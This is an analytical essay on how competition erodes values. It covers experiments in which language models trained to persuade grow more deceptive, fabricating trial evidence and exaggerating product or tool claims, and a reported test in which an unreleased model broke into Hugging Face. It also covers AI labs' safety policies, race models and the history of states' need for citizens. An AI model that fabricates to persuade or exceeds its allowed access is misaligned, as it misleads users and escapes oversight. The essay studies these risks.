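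It is also unclear how much engagement a platform would lose by ranking differently. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* simulates a switch to a chronological feed and finds an average loss of 1.5 retweets per user, though engagement rises in about a third of the months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people recruited in 2024 and reports lower polarization without a loss of engagement. If that result holds up, platforms can change their rankings with less loss of engagement than Zuckerberg feared. It would still be unclear how producers would respond once they learned the new formula.

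### The "Moloch's Bargain" experiment

Researchers can give a language model new incentives and watch what it writes, which is hard to do with a newspaper. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over an audience and checked whether they became less honest. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch represents competition that leads everyone to sacrifice what they value.

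In the experiment, a model wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. El and Zou instructed it to be persuasive but faithful to the source. It wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

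The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one, so 50 percent means no improvement. The last two columns give the share of texts in which another model, GPT-4o, found the problem.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
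| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the speeches and encouragement of unsafe behavior in the posts also increased. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts decreased, the only improvement among the ten combinations of model and problem. One trained model generated a sales pitch that described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description.

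The paper's best-known figures make the effect look larger and neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The 14 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand, which is less than the variation among three measurements of the untrained model. The evidence for Qwen's increase in social media disinformation, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, is much stronger.

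The measures are also crude. The disinformation test counts any number missing from the source, even if the number is true. It did catch a real error in a post about a bombing, where the model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. As in the first experiment, misrepresentation and populism rose, by 18 and 19 percent on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The first audience had consisted of short character biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so it is hard to say which audience better represents real customers.

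In a test with real people, 56 percent of choices (520 of 925) favored the trained Llama model's product descriptions, close to its result with the simulated audience. Only 38 people made these choices, each judging about 25 pairs, so the result is less certain than one from 925 independent answers. The test shows that the trained model was more persuasive, but not whether its false claims were the reason. Neither the real nor the simulated customers ever received the product. A buyer who finds that a watch case is plastic can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalize invented claims in this way.

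### Later experiments

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to an independent test in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. A model playing the prosecutor tried to convince a simulated juror in cases based on 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell more reliably when the model invented something. After being trained only to change the juror's mind, two Qwen models went from about one fabrication per game to more than six against a stubborn juror. The fabrication carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the models had not trained on.

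Part of the increase may not have been deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing their own fabrications, even when the researchers asked them outside the role of prosecutor. Logical arguments were also associated with large changes in the juror's belief, but the training rewarded any method that worked. Instructions to avoid misleading tactics lost most of their effect during training. Penalizing each use of these tactics reduced their use by more than half but made the models considerably less persuasive.

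By contrast, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in deception after a short run of similar training. It also found that training aimed at honesty made the model lie less often.

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to a real market and involved no training. It tested ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram to see what each could deliver. AI agents then rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds, told only to get their tool selected more often, while other AI agents chose tools from these descriptions. Agents running on each of five commercial models claimed more and more, including things their tools usually failed to deliver.

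With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the descriptions became so alike that buyers mostly took whichever tool came first in the list. On Amazon, buyers' success rate fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, close to random choice. The best Amazon tool's share of selections fell from about 63 percent to 11 percent, while tools that could answer almost nothing gained customers.

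This is the harm to honest producers that the structural argument predicts, but the same incentive affected different models very differently. Adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tool returned made Gemini's exaggeration mild. All ten sellers in each market used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a restrained seller would stay restrained among rivals that exaggerate, or how many customers it would lose.

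### When competition erodes values

All these cases fit Dafoe's concept of value erosion. The value at stake is accuracy for a newspaper or a seller, and civility for a party. Some object that human welfare has so far risen alongside competition, but this objection depends largely on the value of human labor.

The first condition is a trade-off. If a sober post reaches as many people as an angry one, a publisher loses nothing by staying sober. Competition must also be close enough that a small advantage matters. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI merchants wrote product listings. The merchants rarely invented features when their product was distinctive, but often did when several sellers offered the same thing. Under competitive pressure, they invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added, even though they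 had been told to be honest.

The people who choose the winner must also either not notice the sacrifice or not mind it. Suppose an exaggeration brings a seller 10 extra sales, and buyers discover it one time in five. On average, the seller ends up with fewer sales only if each discovery loses more than 50. If buyers discover it four times in five, a loss of 13 is enough. Reputation therefore deters exaggeration best where customers can check a claim after buying and can buy again. A publisher that depends on subscriptions has more to lose from a false headline than one that depends on clicks from strangers.

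Yang and colleagues tested a reputation system based on customer complaints, because a platform often can't check claims itself. Merchants with many complaints got lower ratings and sold less, which protected buyers. But losing sales did little by itself to make merchants more honest. They cut back on invented features only when a falling rating also triggered a prompt to reconsider their behavior. The system must also allow for mistaken complaints, because a strong penalty without that allowance cost honest merchants 9 percent of their sales. No version works if misled customers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones.

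Better information can discourage misleading claims without penalties. Tang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace show its own records of what each tool returns beside the seller's description, so that good tools would benefit from the comparison. This is harder for news, because readers rarely learn whether a report was accurate, and many of the most divisive posts contain no false claim to check.

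The law can remove the advantage by binding all competitors at once, like the fine in the two-player example. American law bans deceptive practices in commerce, so a company and its rivals all risk a penalty if they falsely claim that a watch case is silicone. This law doesn't cover campaign speech, and a ban on deception wouldn't stop a party from posting insults. Private rules can fill some of the gap. When El and Zou tried to use OpenAI's service to train one of its models on election content, OpenAI rejected the job, but it allowed the same training for sales and social media.

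Governments may hesitate to impose such rules if they fear weakening their own companies. Dafoe cites Zuckerberg's argument, in notes prepared for an appearance before Congress, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Dafoe adds that because value erosion is gradual, people have time to notice it and agree on a response, but they also may not pay enough attention until new habits have set in.

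## AI developers and their safety commitments

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her almost six seconds earlier. Just over a second before the impact, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the software was driving, because false alarms made the car drive erratically. The company relied on the operator to step in, but she was watching a television show on her phone.

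Uber's team was under pressure from inside and outside the company. According to documents obtained by The New York Times, its cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the operator. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was reporting nearly 5,600 miles in California, though on different roads. Uber's team also hoped to offer driverless rides by the end of the year. The company's new chief executive was due to visit in April, and unnecessary braking, such as for plastic bags, would have made a poor impression.

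The engineers faced a safety-performance trade-off, a choice in which more caution means less speed, capability or market share. Some of their reasons also concerned safety, since a car that brakes unnecessarily can cause a crash. But Uber could have accepted a jerky ride, or kept the second employee who had sat in each test car until a few months before.

The companies that build the most capable AI models face this trade-off with more at stake. The direct assessment of their models covers what users can do with them, from writing software to breaking into networks. The structural assessment covers how much being ahead is worth to a developer, and how that affects developers who say they want to be careful.

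*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI required new monitoring for the training of its most capable models, which adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. The change followed a breach in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rival that skipped the new monitoring could do about a fifth more of this training on the same chips.

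### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before continuing. The company hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would act once models crossed the policy's capability thresholds.

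Anthropic's pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was near. A footnote in the 2024 version went further and said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger.

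Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what others do. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For AI that could double the pace of AI progress, those recommendations call for a strong argument that not even teams backed by a leading state could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for the same level include ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, and published reports with outside review. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that these measures will be enough.

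Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also described three ways in which the old policy hadn't worked as it had hoped. The first was that the policy's thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it could hardly use such results to persuade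 other companies or governments to act.

Meanwhile, the US government had come to prioritize competitiveness over AI safety. The highest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which said that the report's top security standard was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely, but thought this would defeat the pledge's purpose.

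The policy had some effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first version, and Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, which it considered a reasonable burden. But Anthropic kept the pledge only at the levels where doing so was manageable, and withdrew it before the more demanding ones applied.

In April 2026, version 3.1 of the policy clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The current version is 3.4, effective July 8 (Anthropic, 2026). The freedom to pause is less useful to outsiders than the 2023 promise was, because an employee or journalist can't accuse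 the company of breaking a promise if it chooses not to pause.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI had adopted its own competitor clause ten months before version 3.0. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area of dangerous capability if another developer releases a system that reaches the "High" or "Critical" level in that area without comparable safeguards. The areas are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

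OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its safety requirements if another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It presents this clause as a response to shifts in the industry. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are.

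The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for misuse than for accidents. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will provide it. If a rival's model already does, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm, and weakening them adds less risk. The risks of accidents add up across companies. If two companies each take an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10 percent. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to relax precautions against accidents.

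The requirement to stay more careful than the rival prevents a race all the way to the bottom. But if every developer had this clause and used it fully, the others could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

An appendix on competitors in Anthropic's version 3.0 sets out three situations. A "highly capable" model here means roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

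| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one. | It will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. | It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. |
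| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worries people most. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, but its rules make it harder to go ahead quietly. If it goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a comparison with those rivals, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the risk report.

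Even the promises in the table depend on what Anthropic can find out about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell whether a situation applies.

### Why the commitments weakened

The companies themselves cite competition as the explanation, which is convenient because it puts much of the blame on others, but there is some support for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have different founders, investors and structures, yet both wrote down what they would do if a rival were less careful. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test, this suggests that replacing one company's leaders wouldn't have changed much. But Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not arisen, so it was responding to a race it expected, and no particular rival had forced it to act.

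The companies' statements don't fit the explanation that they came to think AI less dangerous. Anthropic complained that it could no longer show that the risk was low. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing people in one field after another and that developers need to slow down enough to handle it safely. Uncertainty probably did matter, because a company has a weak case for an expensive delay when the threshold is unclear.

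Weak regulation is better understood as part of the competitive explanation than as an alternative to it. In the two-player example, each rival could be careful without falling behind once a fine applied to both. Anthropic had expected governments to impose something like that fine by the time the costly safeguards were due, but they hadn't.

Commercial interest is harder to rule out. A company with investors to satisfy would want to release products quickly even if it had no rivals. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team*. That dispute is weak evidence about motives. A company's behavior when it is clearly ahead would be better evidence, because a company that fears its rivals can use the lead to be careful, as Anthropic's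 appendix promises, while one that mainly wants revenue will use it to sell more.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the framework's competitor clause may change. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

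On November 30, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks, and Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This delay and OpenAI's show that a leading developer can still slow down without waiting for an agreement. Both companies gave up time they could have used to make money. But the delays were measured in weeks, and OpenAI's came after an embarrassing break-in. Competition may affect how long a company is willing to pause more than whether it pauses.

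Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top." When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the two-player example, this would add to the payoff for Careful. He acknowledges that the method works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The quick spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports his view, though companies may find it easier to copy a framework than to follow it when it becomes expensive.

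### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how far teams racing to build a powerful AI would cut their precautions. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus its safety level, builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance that the AI works as intended and a 30 percent chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

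Suppose two AI teams each have an ability drawn at random from between 0 and 1, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, the team with the higher score wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If both teams know that one has an ability of 0.7 and the other 0.5, the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.2 without risking defeat. At 0.5, for instance, its score would be 0.2, and the other team could beat it with a safety level just under 0.3. At 0.2, its score is 0.5, which the other team can't beat even with no precautions. The leader's safety level is therefore limited to the gap between the two teams' abilities. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent.

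If neither team knows its own or its rival's ability, each must choose a safety level without knowing who is ahead. When both levels are equal, a team that cuts its own by 1 percentage point raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 51 percent, but each win becomes 1 point less likely to be safe. The cut raises the team's chance of a safe win by 1 percent of its safety level and lowers it by 1 percent of its 50 percent chance of winning. These effects balance at a safety level of 50 percent, so the chance of disaster is also 50 percent, lower than when both teams know both abilities.

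More information raises the danger because it lets teams see when a race is close. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to cut safety, since a small cut usually makes no difference to who wins. If it knows that its rival is just behind, even a small cut can affect the outcome.

Hostility between the teams matters as well. The table compares the case above with one in which each team values a rival's safe success half as much as its own.

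| How much each team values a rival's safe success | Chance of disaster, abilities unknown | Chance of disaster, abilities known |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 67% |
| Half as much as its own | 0% | 42% |

More teams also raise the chance of disaster. With five hostile teams instead of two, it rises from 50 to 80 percent if abilities are unknown, and from 67 to 83 percent if they are known.

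Real developers are closer to the right-hand column, since they publish test scores with each release and customers compare the scores within days. The first promise in Anthropic's appendix is close to what the model predicts for a leader, which can take extra safety precautions until they use up its lead. An equally hostile rival in second place has no lead to use up, so it can't make a similar promise without falling further behind.

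The paper doesn't show that companies should keep everything secret. Its teams learn about one another's abilities but can't make agreements or inspect a rival's precautions before the race ends. If they could, each might promise to be careful as long as the other was, as in the second row of Anthropic's table. The paper also assumes a single finish line and a winner who takes everything. Developers have so far released one AI model after another, which gives them chances to notice problems and gives customers chances to punish careless companies.

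### How much risk a prize is worth

Dafoe approaches the same question for great powers with a different model, the war of attrition. Two players bear rising losses until one gives up and the other takes the prize. Dafoe reports the standard result that each player's expected losses are about a third of the prize's average value to them.

Suppose two players each value a prize at a random amount between 0 and 1, and each knows only their own value. Auction theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions, all auctions in which the person with the highest value wins raise the same amount on average. In one such auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and each person does best by bidding what the prize is worth to them. The seller then receives the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. The players in a war of attrition therefore also pay an average of 1/3 in total. Since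 both bear the same costs until one quits, each pays an average of 1/6, which is a third of the prize's average value of 1/2.

Dafoe then imagines a leader who thinks that winning the AI race would be as good as nuclear war would be bad. He concludes that this leader should be willing to race as long as the chance of nuclear war is no higher than 33 percent.

That step is less reliable than the arithmetic before it. The 33 percent figure is the average cost players end up bearing, not the most a given player would accept. In the example, someone who values the prize at 0.5 quits when the costs reach about 0.19. Someone who values it at 0.9 continues until they reach 1.40, which is more than the prize is worth, because the costs already incurred can't be recovered and a little more might win it. So some leaders would stop far below 33 percent and others would go far above it.

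The percentage also depends on how the prize compares with the disaster. The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If the disaster's loss equals the average prize of 1/2, an expected loss of 1/6 corresponds to a probability of 33 percent. If the disaster is ten times as bad as the prize is good, the probability falls to about 3 percent. But executives or politicians who expect most of the harm to fall on other people may count only part of the loss, which raises the risk they would accept. The calculation also assumes that the winner can still enjoy the prize after a disaster, which seems unlikely if the disaster is a nuclear war.

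Other contests give different results. Dafoe mentions research in which two competitors together spend half the value of a prize, or a quarter each. If both players in a war of attrition value the prize equally and know it, each spends half the prize's value on average. If a disaster would be as bad as the prize is good, the answer could therefore be 25, 33 or 50 percent, depending on the rules.

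Dafoe's more general point still holds, that rational players may accept a considerable risk of disaster for a large enough prize, but only up to a limit. He suspects that real races would be worse than those in the model because leaders would be playing for the first time, might care about honor, and might each believe their own side is more careful. He compares them to people bidding for $10 in an auction where everyone must pay their bid. Together, the bidders can end up paying $100.

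### An experiment with 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment in which 338 participants recruited online played such a race in pairs. Each participant played the role of a company competing with another to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race took nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

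Choosing Unsafe also paid more in each round. But a player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

These rules strongly reward being slightly less careful than a rival. In a nine-round race in the 90 percent group, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. This incentive may help explain why people often chose Unsafe even in the group with the highest risk.

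The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both were wrong. People in the 60 and 90 percent groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy their opponents. When two opponents were level and one had just chosen Safe, the odds that this player would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the other had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

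The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, each extra step of lead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again, so being ahead doesn't seem to have made them more careful.

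The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so someone needs to test the patterns again with new participants. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often people would choose Unsafe without one. And the setbacks hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt millions of others. Still, people were more likely to choose Safe after an opponent had done so, even though the game's rules rewarded Unsafe whatever the opponent did. If people copy what they see a rival do, making caution visible may help.

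### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

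The accord is "morally binding," according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), and leaves room for later legislation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On December 3 the White House set the first deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

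The accord treats the six main American developers alike, so none falls behind the others merely by paying an auditor. But it has no penalty like the fine in the two-player example. A company that hires an undemanding auditor risks some bad publicity, which it may prefer to a delay. Developers in China haven't signed the accord, and American companies often cite them as a reason not to slow down.

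Audits could still help by giving companies better information about one another's precautions. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is of little use while the company can't tell which competitors are careful, and OpenAI's clause requires it to compare its safeguards with a rival's.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies might learn more than auditors who visit. In the fall, Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators," outsiders with about the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced a pilot with four research groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Amodei could fairly call this a race to the top, although the accord had encouraged similar steps between the two announcements.

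### Proposals for shared limits

Auditors and evaluators cannot slow the race by themselves. In the essay he published with the November delay, Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also control the pace of the most advanced development and limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself. In the meantime, Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

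In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz has a point, because Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and it matters a good deal how he would find that out.

Also on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The agreement would put all participants under the same rule, which Anthropic said was missing when it withdrew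 its pledge. But the companies would need a way to punish any member that broke the rule, and an agreement among rivals to hold back products might count as a cartel under American competition law unless the government took part.

They would also need to agree on how to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts about as well as if it had narrowed the next word to ten equally likely choices, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and, unlike ordinary tests, doesn't run out of hard questions.

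In a December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much better at them without making it better at predicting text. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a similar weakness, since it limited defenses while both superpowers kept adding warheads.

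Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. If the companies later agree on limits, they will need such figures to check that everyone is complying. Without an agreement, sharing the figures will have shown them more precisely how close the race is, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model that knowledge makes a disaster more likely.

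## Replaceable labor and the state's need for its citizens

Governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to run it, while a company needs employees and customers. A machine that replaces workers has direct effects on output and on the people who lose their jobs. It also has the structural effect of making rulers and employers need people less in general, which weakens the bargaining position even of those whose jobs are safe.

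Suppose a ruler can spend 10 on schooling and legal rights. If the state's income comes from skilled workers, the spending raises revenue by 30, a net gain of 20. If the income comes from machines, it raises revenue by only 3, a net loss of 7. The same selfish ruler would therefore spend the money only in the first case.

Most states would fall in between. If workers provide a share *s* of the state's income, the spending raises revenue by 3 + 27*s*, which is more than 10 when *s* is above about 26 percent. Machines could therefore take over much of the economy before the incentive reversed.

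Rulers also want to stay in power. Suppose staying in power is worth 200 to the ruler, and neglecting the population adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing it. Avoiding that risk is worth 10, so even with an income from machines, the ruler comes out 3 ahead by building the schools. If better surveillance cuts the added risk to 1 percentage point, avoiding it is worth only 2, and building the schools leaves the ruler 5 worse off.

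### Railways and mass armies

The railways that hurried Europe's governments in 1914 had also made them need far more soldiers. Earlier armies got most of their food from the land they marched through. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they stayed in one place.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. In the war years of the 17th, 18th and 19th centuries, these countries had on average 1.6 to 1.8 percent of their people in the military. In the 20th century the share rose to 3.4 percent, and the average force grew from about 480,000 to 2.8 million. Each additional thousand kilometers of railway was associated with about 44,000 more troops.

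Onorato and colleagues found no general jump in army size after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army. France's army was about twice as large in 1794 as at its previous peak in 1747. In 1918 it was more than six times as large as Napoleon's army in 1812.

The paper cites research showing that governments that expected war tended to nationalize their railways without building more track, which suggests that states did not build more railways because they wanted big armies. It also compares Britain's forces in 1813 and 1917. The navy, which had little use for trains, grew by a little over 150 percent, while the army grew by more than 1,200 percent. Other inventions that helped only armies could explain some of this difference.

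Recruitment also changed. Until 1872, a wealthy Frenchman could pay someone else to serve in his place. Countries with longer rail networks were more likely to have universal conscription, which does not exempt the rich in this way, but were no more likely to have conscription in general. Governments now needed soldiers from every class, which gave each class some bargaining power.

Most of the evidence that people gained from this bargaining position comes from other work. Onorato and colleagues cite studies, some by Scheve and Stasavage themselves, that link the mass wars of the 20th century to lower top incomes and more progressive taxes. Others have linked these wars to the growth of welfare states, and a handful of countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of the First World War. But the wars also destroyed a lot of capital, which would have lowered top incomes even without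 bargaining. It is also hard to tell whether governments granted rights because they needed soldiers or found soldiers more easily because people already had rights. Democracies mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other states, which fits either explanation.

Missiles and guided weapons later reduced the need for soldiers. After 1970 the share of the population under arms in wartime fell by about 2 percentage points, roughly to its level before armies used railways. This evidence is weaker, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the link between cruise missiles and this decline disappears if both world wars are excluded.

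The decline of conscription is a partial test of what happens when a state needs its people less. Britain ended it in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and people in both countries kept their votes. But both governments still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

### Oil and the need to tax

A government that earns enough from oil has little need to tax its people, and so little need to bargain with them. It can also use the money to reward supporters. Political scientists call countries that live on such income rentier states. They use a broader term, the "resource curse," for the harm that natural wealth seems to do. Here it refers to the idea that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power.

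Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this idea in 2011 with data going back to 1800. After accounting for lasting differences between countries, they found no sign of a curse. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that 45 had benefited or been unaffected, since most had become more democratic over time.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the late 1970s. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person. In poorer countries, foreign companies kept most of the profits until a wave of nationalizations in the 1970s.

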